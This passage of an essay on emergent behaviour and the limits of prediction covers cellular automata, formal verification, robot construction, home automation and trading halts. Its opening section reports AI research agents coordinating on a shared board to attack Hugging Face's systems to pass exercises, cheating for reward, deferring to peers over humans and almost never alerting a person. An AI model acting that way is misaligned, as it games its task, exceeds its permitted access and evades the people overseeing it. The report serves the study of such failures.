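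The exercises discussed on the board support this. Of the 898 exercises in OpenAI's tests, 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed there. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. OpenAI had in effect run a perturbation test by accident, since it blocked the intended route for some agents but not others, and the blocked agents looked for another. Working time may explain some of the difference, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an agent with an unsolved exercise presumably works for longer.

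If breaking into Hugging Face had been an end in itself, the agents should have continued after it proved useless for passing the exercises. The successor that handed out so many assignments pursued the attack because Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the exercises. It seemed to stop pursuing it when others found no sign of a connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. The behaviour of the rest is harder to interpret because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, but nobody can tell whether the group would have dropped the attack on its own.

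Nobody designed the attack, therefore, but the agents used it to get a passing mark rather than to do the assigned task. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. OpenAI found cases in training where a model had cheated and received a reward for it, and such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model. The designers did not intend the agents to pursue a pass by any route, but each agent probably acquired that goal in training, before it had met any of the others.

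No person had assigned the remaining aim, which was to help the whole board pass. Some agents gave up their own chances of passing for it by running experiments that were likely to wreck their exercises. One volunteered to test a way of restarting its system and never came back. Agents can't have done these things to pass their own exercises, so this behaviour is the best evidence that the group had a goal of its own.

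But the volunteers often had less to lose than it appears. Many had already seen the calculated flag in a way that they believed would disqualify them. One agent with a very large remaining budget first objected that it would forfeit its chance, then gave in under pressure from others and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that invented the reporting programs chose passing over helping the others when the two clearly conflicted. Shortly before submitting its answer, it deleted its own reporting program because the risk to its exercise seemed too high for the benefit.

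Most agents also gave away discoveries without asking for anything in return, and METR saw no sign of agents leaving shared work to others while pursuing only their own exercises. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to unofficial channels. If so, OpenAI did intend the agents to cooperate, though not through those channels or for that purpose.

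The group also affected how its members behaved. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead, as if it had the authority to decide. Occasionally this restrained them. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed.

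Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. Agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, so this figure doesn't measure how persuasive the board was. A more informative experiment would give agents exercises they can solve, let them find a board full of requests for help, and put them at a disadvantage if they help. If they still helped, and kept helping after passing their own exercises, they would be treating the others' success as a goal in itself. Running the same agents without a board would show how much of the attack needed a group.

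## Why knowing the rules does not always allow prediction

Someone who can read a system's rules, or even wrote them, may still be unable to predict what it will do. Holland and Melhuish programmed their own robots and expected them to leave frisbees in a loose group, but the robots made a tight cluster. Prediction can fail for three reasons. The rules may combine in too many ways to test, the question may be one that no procedure can answer for every system, or the answer may take too long to work out.

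### Too many combinations

Thirty rules can form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, sets of any size. Testing every set at one per second would take 34 years. Testing each rule alone would take half a minute but would reveal very little about how the rules combine.

Such a tester would miss the cat deaths in Dwarf Fortress. Adams's explanation of them involves five rules, and if all five were needed, testing any smaller group would not have revealed the problem. In a game with 30 rules, the tester could try all 31,930 combinations of one to four rules without seeing a cat die, and would still have 142,506 groups of five to test.

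Testing with all the rules switched on, as in the finished game, is not enough because a rule does nothing until its conditions hold. In the bakery example, a tester who always gave the character a few coins never saw it steal. If each of the 30 rules depends on one condition that can be true or false, there are again about 1.07 billion situations to try.

Programmers can skip most combinations of rules, because two rules affect each other only if one changes something that the other uses, directly or through other rules. This requires an accurate list of what each rule uses. Adams had only blood in mind when he wrote the rule about wet feet, so such a list could easily have left out alcohol.

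### Questions that no procedure can always answer

A tester with enough time could check any finite list of combinations, but no amount of time is enough to answer some questions about Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid or row of cells that all follow the same local rule and change at the same time. Its grid has no edges. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive.

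Some patterns travel across the grid. The glider has five live cells: three in a row, one directly above the right-hand end of the row, and one a row above that, over the middle cell of the three. After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. A larger pattern, the glider gun, emits a new glider every 30 steps. A stream of gliders can therefore carry a message, with a glider for each 1 and a gap for each 0.

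Streams can also perform logical operations, because two gliders that meet in the right way destroy each other. Suppose message A crosses the steady stream from a gun. Each glider in A destroys one of the gun's gliders, and each gap in A lets one through, so the gun's stream now carries NOT A. If that stream crosses a second message, B, a glider in B survives only where NOT A has a gap, which is where A had a glider. The surviving gliders in B therefore represent A AND B. These operations can be combined to build any logic circuit.

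A computer also needs memory. Two gliders fired at a stationary block can pull it closer, and three can push it away, so the block's distance can store a number. A control circuit with two such counters can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, given unlimited space and time. Enthusiasts have built computers in the Game of Life, including one that runs Tetris.

These computers connect the Game of Life to a theorem that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. It says that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument is short:

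1. Suppose that a program called Halts could always tell this correctly.
2. Use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and asks Halts whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Halts answers yes, Contrary runs for ever. If Halts answers no, Contrary stops.
3. Give Contrary its own text. If Halts predicts that Contrary will stop, it runs for ever, and if Halts predicts that it will run for ever, it stops. Halts is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

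No procedure can take any starting pattern and any target pattern in the Game of Life and always determine correctly whether the target will ever appear. Mathematicians call such a question *undecidable*. If the procedure existed, it could be used to find out whether any program stops. One could build a Life computer that runs the program and assembles a marker, found nowhere else, if and only if the program stops, and then use the procedure to determine whether the marker will appear. But Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

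Anyone who keeps running the pattern will eventually see the target if it appears. The hard part is confirming that it will never appear. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every pattern. Particular patterns, such as the R pentomino, may settle down soon enough for a simulation to answer the question.

Rule 110, an even simpler automaton that works on a single row of 0s and 1s, has the same power. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Cook had earlier proved that this rule can carry out any computation if the row starts with the program in the middle and suitable repeating patterns on either side.

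*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides the proof that Rule 110 can imitate any computer into two steps. Rule 110 can imitate a large class of cyclic tag systems, which repeatedly remove the first digit from a string of 0s and 1s and, if it was a 1, add the next entry from a fixed list to the end. One system in that class can imitate any computer. Rule 110 never stops, so the undecidable questions about it concern what appears in the row. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives the example of whether a structure labelled F will ever appear, given the middle part of the starting row.

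### The cost of an exact answer

These proofs rely on unlimited space. A game or robot controller has a finite number of states, and if nothing in it happens by chance, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there. Following it until then shows everything it will ever do. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues trained were small enough for this, and they traced what would happen from all 225 situations. But 100 cells with two states each have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible combinations. A computer that examined a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them all.

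Following 100 cells for 1,000 steps takes only 100,000 updates, and a run may start repeating long before it has passed through every possible state. The amount of computation becomes a problem when someone asks about every starting state or the very distant future. Wolfram (1985) points out in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that finding a pattern's ultimate fate in a finite version of a universal automaton (one that can carry out any computation) is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps a vast amount of time. Specialists doubt that a fast general method exists, but nobody has proved that there isn't one.

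Other automata can be predicted without calculating every step. In Rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, so an isolated run of black cells loses one cell from each end at every step. After 400 steps, a run of 1,001 black cells has 1,001 − 2 × 400 = 201 left.

Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if it has no such short cut, so finding the outcome takes about as much work as the process itself. He argues that a short cut requires a predictor capable of more sophisticated computation than the system. A universal system can already carry out any computation, so no predictor can have this advantage in general. Bedau's weak emergence depends on the same absence of short cuts.

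Part of this limit on prediction is a theorem. If an automaton can imitate computers efficiently, no formula as quick as Rule 128's can predict every pattern in it. Such a formula would give the result of any computation after a billion steps in little more time than it takes to write down the number of steps, and theorists have proved that some long computations cannot be shortened that much.

People first assumed that Rule 110 needed exponentially many steps to imitate a computation. If it did, even an enormous short cut through its steps might have saved no time on the computation. Cook reports that Neary and Woods removed this doubt by showing that a polynomial number of steps is enough, a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the computation's length.

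Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting the state of a Rule 110 cell after a given number of steps is P-complete. Direct simulation can do this in polynomial time. If many processors working in parallel could do it drastically faster, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

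Rule 110 is a universal automaton, but some of its runs are easy to predict. A row of all 0s, for example, never changes. Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, notes that one can also skip ahead a limited number of steps where the row contains only a few well-separated structures. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding that one must simulate Rule 110 step by step "without shortcuts".

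A single rule can also perform several steps at once, but it needs a larger table. Rule 110 has a table of 8 entries, one for each combination of states of a cell and its two neighbours. Computing six cells six steps ahead requires the current states of the 18 cells that can affect them, so the table needs 2¹⁸ = 262,144 entries.

Wolfram's broader claim, that irreducibility is common in nature, is a conjecture. In 1985 he conceded that the known ways of building computers out of physical systems were "arcane", and that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only there. He later appealed to what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Under this principle, according to Wolfram Science, almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is universal. He also "strongly suspect[s]" that systems which look complex but allow short cuts are very rare. Much of the support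 comes from simulations in which nobody has found a short cut, which is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

### Any number of components

Beckers and colleagues tested groups of one to five robots. A manufacturer might want to promise that such robots will never jam, however many a customer buys. For a fixed number of components with finitely many states, a computer can in principle check every combination of their states. But Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no general procedure can determine whether a property holds for every number of components.

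*Keeping a Crowd Safe*, a survey by Esparza (2014), gives a short proof that no general procedure can determine from the rules whether some row of components, however long, will reach a given state. Turing's model of a computer has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Each component in a row can imitate one cell by storing its symbol, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's current state, and by exchanging messages with its left and right neighbours. If the machine reaches its final state, it has used only finitely many cells, so a long enough row will reach that state too. If the machine never does, no row of any length will. A procedure that could check rows of every length would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

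This proof needs components that can distinguish their left and right neighbours. Esparza considers crowds of identical components without identities and asks whether any of them can ever reach an unsafe state. That question is decidable for all crowd sizes at once, and the amount of computation needed depends on how the components communicate. A "leader" in the table is a component that starts in a different state from the others.

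| How the components communicate | Worst-case cost, as the components' program gets larger |
|---|---|
| One broadcasts and all the others must react | Time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials |
| They share a memory that one component can lock | Memory can grow exponentially |
| They interact in pairs | Time is polynomial without a leader; memory can grow exponentially with one |
| They share a memory that anyone can overwrite | Time is polynomial without a leader; with one, the problem is NP-complete, so probably not polynomial |

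The overwritable memory resembles the traces insects use to coordinate, and the pairs resemble robots that affect one another only when they meet. But Esparza's components have no positions in space, so the results don't transfer directly to robots in an arena.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem with a cutoff, a number of components for which the result of the check also holds for all larger numbers. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) warns that a general cutoff may be too large to use. In one of its examples, a component can reach a certain state only if there are at least 16 components, so tests with 15 or fewer would miss it.

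### Simple laws at a larger scale

These theorems all concern what a single method can do across every pattern, program or crowd. They don't show that a particular system is unpredictable. Despite Turing's theorem, a programmer can see that a program which just prints one word will stop. A computer in the Game of Life works only because somebody placed its parts exactly, and a single stray glider can ruin it. Nobody has shown that boids or puck-pushing robots can carry out any computation, and robots that turn through random angles would be poorly suited to forming circuits.

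People also seldom need to know the state of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for laws that describe automata less precisely. They worked mainly with the 256 elementary rules, which include rules 110 and 128. In these rules, each cell in a row has two states and responds only to itself and its two nearest neighbours.

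Their method, coarse-graining, merges each block of N cells into one large cell and discards some of the information in the block. They then looked for a new rule that satisfies

merge(row after N steps of the old rule) = one step of the new rule applied to merge(starting row)

This has to hold exactly for every starting row, so one can merge the cells at the start and run only the new rule.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then followed Rule 128. This works because a run of three or more black cells can come only from a run that was two cells longer at the previous step, so long runs shrink predictably, whatever happens around them. Merging the cells removes every structure less than three cells wide, including most of what made the pattern look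 random. A change to one of these small structures can spread without limit through the original rows, but it leaves the rows of blocks the same.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped equivalents. At first, Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether they had failed on these rules because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspected a lack of computing power.

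The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds. It includes rules that were already simple, and a coarse version need not be simpler than the original. The most informative cases are those in which the new rule is easy to predict:

| Original automaton | Cells per block | Large-scale law | Detail lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 3 | Long black runs shrink at both ends | Everything less than three cells wide |
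| Rule 110 | 5 | The combination 01010 never appears after the start | Everything else |
| A universal automaton with 14 states per cell | 2 | Three kinds of lasting structure stay where they are | All other activity |

Rule 146 may be irreducible, but nobody has proved it. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be universal, and they call its simple law trivial. *Prediction* (2010) overstates their result by calling Rule 110 relatively simple and predictable at a coarser scale.

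Other coarse versions of Rule 110 keep much more detail. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 combinations because the distinctions they removed made no difference in the long run. For the same reason, the coarse version was as hard to predict as the original.

The automaton with 14 states is more interesting because it can imitate every other cellular automaton and its large-scale law still describes something visible. But its inventors had left parts of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found the law after filling the gaps with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged. They argued from further experiments that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough, but many of the resulting laws could be as uninformative as the one about 01010.

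### Questions that remain answerable

Averages are often predictable when the details are not. *Prediction* gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the pressure in the room is still easy to predict.

Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, shows how this works with readable rules. Each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. On a ring of 100 cells with 30 cars, every jam eventually clears and all the cars move at every step. With 70 cars there are only 30 gaps, so in the long run 30 cars move at each step, and the average speed settles at 30/70, or about 0.43 cells per step. The starting positions don't affect either average, although they determine which cars wait and when. The earlier argument about pucks similarly lets us predict a single pile without predicting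 any robot's path. An average is much less useful to someone worried about a rare event, such as a cat drinking a mug of beer.

Prediction is also easier over short periods. In the Game of Life, a change can spread by at most one cell per step, so a cell's state ten steps from now depends only on the 441 cells in the 21 × 21 square centred on it. A glider 100 cells away cannot affect that cell in that time.

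Engineers use short horizons in *bounded model checking*, which examines all runs up to a chosen length. *Bounded model checking of infinite state systems* (Schuele and Schneider, 2006) describes how the method turns the question into a logical formula, and a solver then looks for values that make it true. If the formula describes a failure within 20 steps and the solver proves that no such values exist, the system is safe for 20 steps, but the proof does not rule out a failure at step 21.

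Other questions have answers that hold for every run of any length. For example, the pattern 01010 never appears in Rule 110 after the starting row. Any five adjacent cells depend on only seven cells in the previous row, and none of the 2⁷ = 128 combinations of those seven cells produces 01010. Checking these combinations is enough to prove the result for every starting row and every later step, even while the row is carrying out a computation whose result nobody can predict.

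Such proofs don't have to list every state of a system. According to *Parametric Verification* (2019), methods that store large sets of states as compact diagrams can efficiently check models with more than 10²⁰ states. For example, the statement "the first cell is on" describes half of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states of 100 cells.

*Inductive Statements for Regular Transition Systems* (2024) uses invariants, which are statements that, once true, remain true after every possible step. If an invariant is true at the start, it is true in every state the system can reach. It may also be true in states the system never reaches. If some of those are unsafe, the invariant cannot prove that the system is safe, even if it is.

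## Setting limits without predicting every outcome

Someone who cannot predict a system may still be able to prove that it will never do a particular thing, as with the pattern 01010 in Rule 110. Designers can build such limits in on purpose by making every rule preserve an invariant. The proof that the property then always holds is short:

1. The property holds in the starting state.
2. If it holds before a step, it also holds afterwards, whichever rule acts.
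3. It therefore holds after one step, so it holds after two, and so on for any number of steps.

The argument doesn't depend on the order in which the rules act, so nobody has to work out that order.

### A ceiling on two prices

Suppose that profnath and bordeebook, the Amazon sellers whose scripts drove up the price of a book about flies, had each added a ceiling of $200:

profnath's new price = the smaller of $200 and 0.9983 × bordeebook's price

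bordeebook's new price = the smaller of $200 and 1.270589 × profnath's price

The invariant is that neither price exceeds $200. If both prices start below that, each update sets one of them to $200 or less and doesn't change the other, so the invariant always holds. It still holds if a seller changes a multiplier or runs a script ten times as often. If bordeebook starts at $135, it reaches the ceiling in two rounds and stays there, with profnath at $199.66. The proof doesn't show whether $200 is a sensible price for the book.

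The second step of the proof has to cover every rule that can change a price. The table shows what happens after four small changes, again with both prices starting below $200.

| Change | Highest price for profnath | Highest price for bordeebook | Does the $200 limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bordeebook has a ceiling | $199.66 | $200 | Yes |
| Only profnath has a ceiling | $200 | $254.12 | No |
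| Both have one, but bordeebook later adds $3.99 for postage after applying it | $200 | $203.99 | No |
| Only bordeebook has one, and profnath starts to follow a third seller who has none | No limit | $200 | No |

The first and last rows use the same formula for profnath. The formula was safe only because of whose price it followed, and an outsider made it unsafe without changing the code.

### Promises between separately built parts

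Even without a ceiling, profnath's script won't set a price above $200 if the price it follows has never exceeded $200. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, which computer scientists developed around 1980 for programs that run at the same time, builds a proof from conditional guarantees like this one. Each builder states what a component needs from the others and what it guarantees, then checks that component alone. Somebody also has to check that the guarantees cover all the needs. For 100 scripts, that means 100 separate checks and a comparison of the needs and guarantees, instead of tests of all 4,950 pairs.

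Two components can each rely on the other's guarantee without the reasoning being circular, because each builder has proved that their component will keep its guarantee as long as every component has kept its own up to that point. If a guarantee were ever broken, there would have to be a first failure. Every guarantee would have held until then, and the builders' proofs rule out a failure in those circumstances, so no guarantee is ever broken.

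This argument works only for guarantees that something will never happen. If two robots are each required to move as soon as the other has moved, both can meet the requirement by standing still forever. A designer who wants the work finished needs a separate argument that it will progress. The method also depends on people writing down their assumptions, which Adams had no reason to do for his rule about wet feet in Dwarf Fortress.

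### Robots that build to order

Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, needed both kinds of argument. They wanted small climbing robots to build any structure a user asked for out of foam bricks, without a leader or messages about the building's progress. Each robot carries one brick at a time, can climb or descend a step one brick high, and detects only nearby bricks and robots. It cannot push a brick into a gap between two others. If the robots put bricks wherever the finished structure needed them, they would soon create cliffs they couldn't climb and gaps they couldn't fill.

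Before the work starts, a program called a compiler turns the target into a flat map. The map gives the final height of the stack at each site and uses arrows to show the direction of travel between neighbouring sites. Every site must lie on a route from the first brick, called the seed, to an exit, with no step higher than one brick, and the arrows must not form a loop. The compiler adds arrows a row at a time and backtracks when they form a loop or cut off a site. It either finds a map or establishes that none exists for that seed. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of sites. Deng, Hua and colleagues report in *Compiler for Scalable Construction by the TERMES Robot Collective* that the original compiler performed poorly on larger structures, and they reformulated the task to speed it up.

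All the robots carry the same map and follow the same rules. A robot fetches a brick, circles the structure until it finds the seed, climbs on and follows the arrows. To add its brick to a site, it moves one site further on and places the brick behind it. It may do this only if:

- the site is still below its final height
- every site from which an arrow leads to it is higher or already finished
- every site to which an arrow leads from it is at the same height, or will end up at least two bricks higher or lower, so that robots never step between the two.

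Suppose the target is a row of four sites with final heights of 1, 2, 2 and 1, starting from the seed.

| Bricks added | Seed | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Once a robot has placed the first brick on A, the next robot may not add another there, because B is still at ground level and the drop would be two bricks high. Neighbouring heights never differ by more than one brick wherever robots have to walk. In a structure with branches, the order of the bricks varies from run to run, but any number of robots will still finish with the same building.

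Werfel and colleagues also prove that the robots never get stuck. Suppose that the structure is unfinished but no site can take a brick. Each unfinished site must then be blocked by an unfinished neighbour, which is itself blocked by another, and so on. Two neighbours can never block each other, and the arrows contain no loops, so the chain must end at a site that nothing blocks, which contradicts the assumption.

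The proof relies on every robot following the rules. A robot checks only adjacent sites, and the bricks there indicate the state of the rest of the structure only because other robots laid them under the same conditions. People can also add or remove bricks during the work if they keep to the rules. But suppose somebody in the example put a brick on C when only A had one. A would have to wait for B, B would be a gap between two bricks, and C would already be finished. No site would satisfy the conditions, so the robots would keep circling without ever placing their bricks.

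The proof also doesn't cover the hardware. In a four-hour trial, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times. It picked up a brick on all 36 attempts and placed one on 27 out of 30. The experimenters corrected small errors by hand and reset the robot six times, for reasons that included an unreported low battery, dust on a sensor and a fall off the structure. In two filmed clips, three robots laid 9 bricks in 23 minutes and 16 bricks in 31 minutes without an error, but the clips don't show how often errors happen.

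### Telephone features that clash

Werfel and colleagues could prove so much because they wrote all the rules together. Telephone companies added their rules over many years as features, which are optional additions to a service, such as call forwarding. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues note in *Feature interaction* (2002) that developers usually build and test each feature in isolation.

In one of their examples, with names added here, Anna has blocked calls from her telephone to Carl. Ben forwards his calls to Carl when his line is busy. Anna rings Ben while he is on another call. If the network forwards her call, it connects her to the number she blocked, and if it doesn't, Ben's forwarding has failed. Each feature works properly by itself. Checking can find this clash, but somebody has to decide whose request takes priority, because Anna and Ben have asked for incompatible things.

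Such clashes were common. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight widely used features. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had documented interactions, 37 in all. Some arose because a telephone can send so few signals. A brief press on the hook, for example, adds a third person to a conversation under three-way calling but switches between two callers under call waiting. The network usually removed the ambiguity by turning one feature off while the other was active, but customers then lost part of what they had paid for and had to learn when a feature would be unavailable.

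In the *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, the computer scientist Pamela Zave answers "Not a chance" to the suggestion that internet telephony will stop features from clashing. She writes that it relieves only the shortage of signals, while decentralisation and deregulation create new opportunities for clashes.

### Checking the rules of a home

People who aren't programmers now face this problem in home automation. Residents write rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an action, often for devices from several manufacturers. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a home with three sensible rules. A robot vacuum cleaner runs on a schedule, movement in the entrance hall marks somebody as present, and the front door unlocks in the daytime when somebody is present. When the vacuum cleaner drives through the hall in the daytime while nobody is home, the system marks somebody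 as present and unlocks the door.

A motion sensor and the layout of the hall connect the vacuum cleaner with the door, although none of the rules links the two. *Cracking IoT Security* (Quantrill, Khajehnouri and colleagues, 2026) calls such results "interaction threats" and attributes them to hidden dependencies, conflicting triggers and overlapping conditions.

Delays cause trouble too. Suppose one rule runs a fan for 15 minutes when carbon dioxide is high, and another runs it for 5 minutes when somebody comes home. If the carbon dioxide rises just after the person arrives, the second rule switches the fan off while the air is still bad. *TAPFixer* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that accounts for these delays and for physical effects such as heat and smoke. The tool makes a model of the rules, searches for a sequence of events that breaks a stated safety property, and then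 tries to repair the rules.

Researchers collected 1,177 rules from two home automation platforms, randomly combined them into 110 groups of 15 to 30, and checked each group against 53 properties.

| Result | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Property already held | 586 | 10.1% |
| Violation found and repaired | 4,544 | 77.9% |
| Violation found but not repaired | 700 | 12.0% |

The tool found a violation in nine out of ten checks, but the rate in real homes may be lower because nobody chose these combinations of rules to live with. Some of the properties also fail in a home with no rules, because nothing there enforces them.

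Yu and colleagues also compared detection tools on 21 test cases. Two older tools missed faults that involved delays or physical effects, and a third covered physical effects but missed several faults. A fourth failed only on a rule that opened a water valve for 10 minutes when a larger fire might need 15. TAPFixer found the faults in all 21 cases, although its developers had added the water valve themselves. Its estimates of physical effects come from a few homes, and the developers warn that these estimates may be less accurate elsewhere.

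SHACR uses a language model and a graph that shows which devices affect which others. Marghalani and colleagues measure its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of real conflicts that a tool finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect tool scores 1. The language model scored 0.59 alone, 0.79 with the graph, and 0.95 with both the graph and worked examples. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.79 would mean that the tool missed 21 of every 100 real conflicts and that 21 of every 100 warnings were false. The test was fairly easy, with 203 rules across 70 apartments, or about three per apartment.

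The tool can trace the path from the vacuum cleaner to the door only because the graph records that the vacuum cleaner sets off the motion sensor. If nobody had entered that fact, the language model would have had to guess it. The invariant is therefore reliable only to the extent that the description of the home is complete and accurate.

### Stopping a market for a few minutes

Regulators cannot inspect every trading script and all the scripts it might interact with, but they can limit what happens while the scripts run. According to *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, from America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency approved a trial of trading halts for single shares in June 2010, after the crash that May, and approved a successor called Limit Up-Limit Down on 31 May 2012. Under the newer rule, a share may trade only within a band around its recent average price.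 If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

The band is an invariant that the exchanges enforce whatever the scripts do. But it limits each move, not the total change, because a new band forms around the new price after every halt. Ten successive falls of 5 per cent would lower a price by about 40 per cent.

On 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy set off heavy selling that tested the rule severely. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before trading opened at 9.30, a large fund that follows the S&P 500 share index had fallen more than 5 per cent below its last closing price. There were 1,278 halts that day. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that about 85 per cent affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and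 are themselves traded like a share. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 to 327 exchange-traded products, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

Normally, traders keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund becomes cheaper than its shares, they buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the funds' underlying securities did not begin trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of safeguards against a collapse in prices. Fund prices then dropped quickly, which triggered hundreds of halts, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The safeguards at the opening had apparently weakened the correction that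 the funds relied on, much as one telephone feature can disable another.

This can't be the whole explanation. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly that morning, although its shares trade on Nasdaq, where the New York delays did not apply. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) also blames differences in how and when the exchanges responded. Nobody can repeat the morning without the halts to find out whether prices would have fallen further. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that fund providers, traders and exchange officials surveyed afterwards agreed that the rule should change but disagreed on how.

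### Fixing one case at a time

Game developers often wait for something to go wrong and then fix that case, as Adams did with the drunken cats. In a game where members of a faction do not attack each other, a developer can end a feud between two characters by putting them in the same faction. This fix is quick, and the rest of the world can still produce surprises, which players may enjoy.

It also protects only the characters the developer has thought of. A town of 20 characters has 190 pairs, and the next feud may involve a different one. If members of a faction also defend one another, the fix will draw each of the two characters into the other's fights. A general limit, such as a rule that guards may never kill anybody over a fine below 100 gold pieces, would have protected City-Swimmer and every other petty thief in Oblivion, including those no tester had watched. But the developer would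 have to check everything that can make a guard attack, because a rule that treated a thief's resistance as a separate crime could let guards kill petty thieves again.

Testing can show roughly how often failures still happen. If each run has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent for 3,000 runs gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

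A tester who has seen no failure in 3,000 runs can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. That rate would still mean about 1,000 failures if players started the game a million times. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

The calculation covers only the conditions in the test, so 3,000 runs with money in the character's purse would not reveal the bakery theft. The runs must also be independent, unlike City-Swimmer's repeated deaths after one saved game. If a developer changes a rule, the earlier runs apply only to the old version of the program.

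### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will always have accidents that their designers did not foresee. A system is complex when its parts affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard for operators to see. It is tightly coupled when one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

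The cats' deaths came from complex interactions, but the coupling was loose, so Adams could spend days looking for the cause. The 2010 crash combined complex interactions with tight coupling. Trading halts loosen the coupling by giving people time to think. Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts and therefore interactions, which fairly describes what went wrong in August 2015.

Berkeley researchers, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with studies of what they called high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control seemed to be the kind of system Perrow had in mind, yet they had few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes, and letting the person closest to a problem decide, so that even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

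The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. In 1968, for instance, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland near the radar station it was there to watch. Its patrol was a safeguard against false alarms, but if it had hit the station, the sudden loss of contact could have looked like the start of an attack. Other critics of the Berkeley group argue that carriers and air traffic control are less tightly coupled than they appear, since an aircraft can usually circle and try again.

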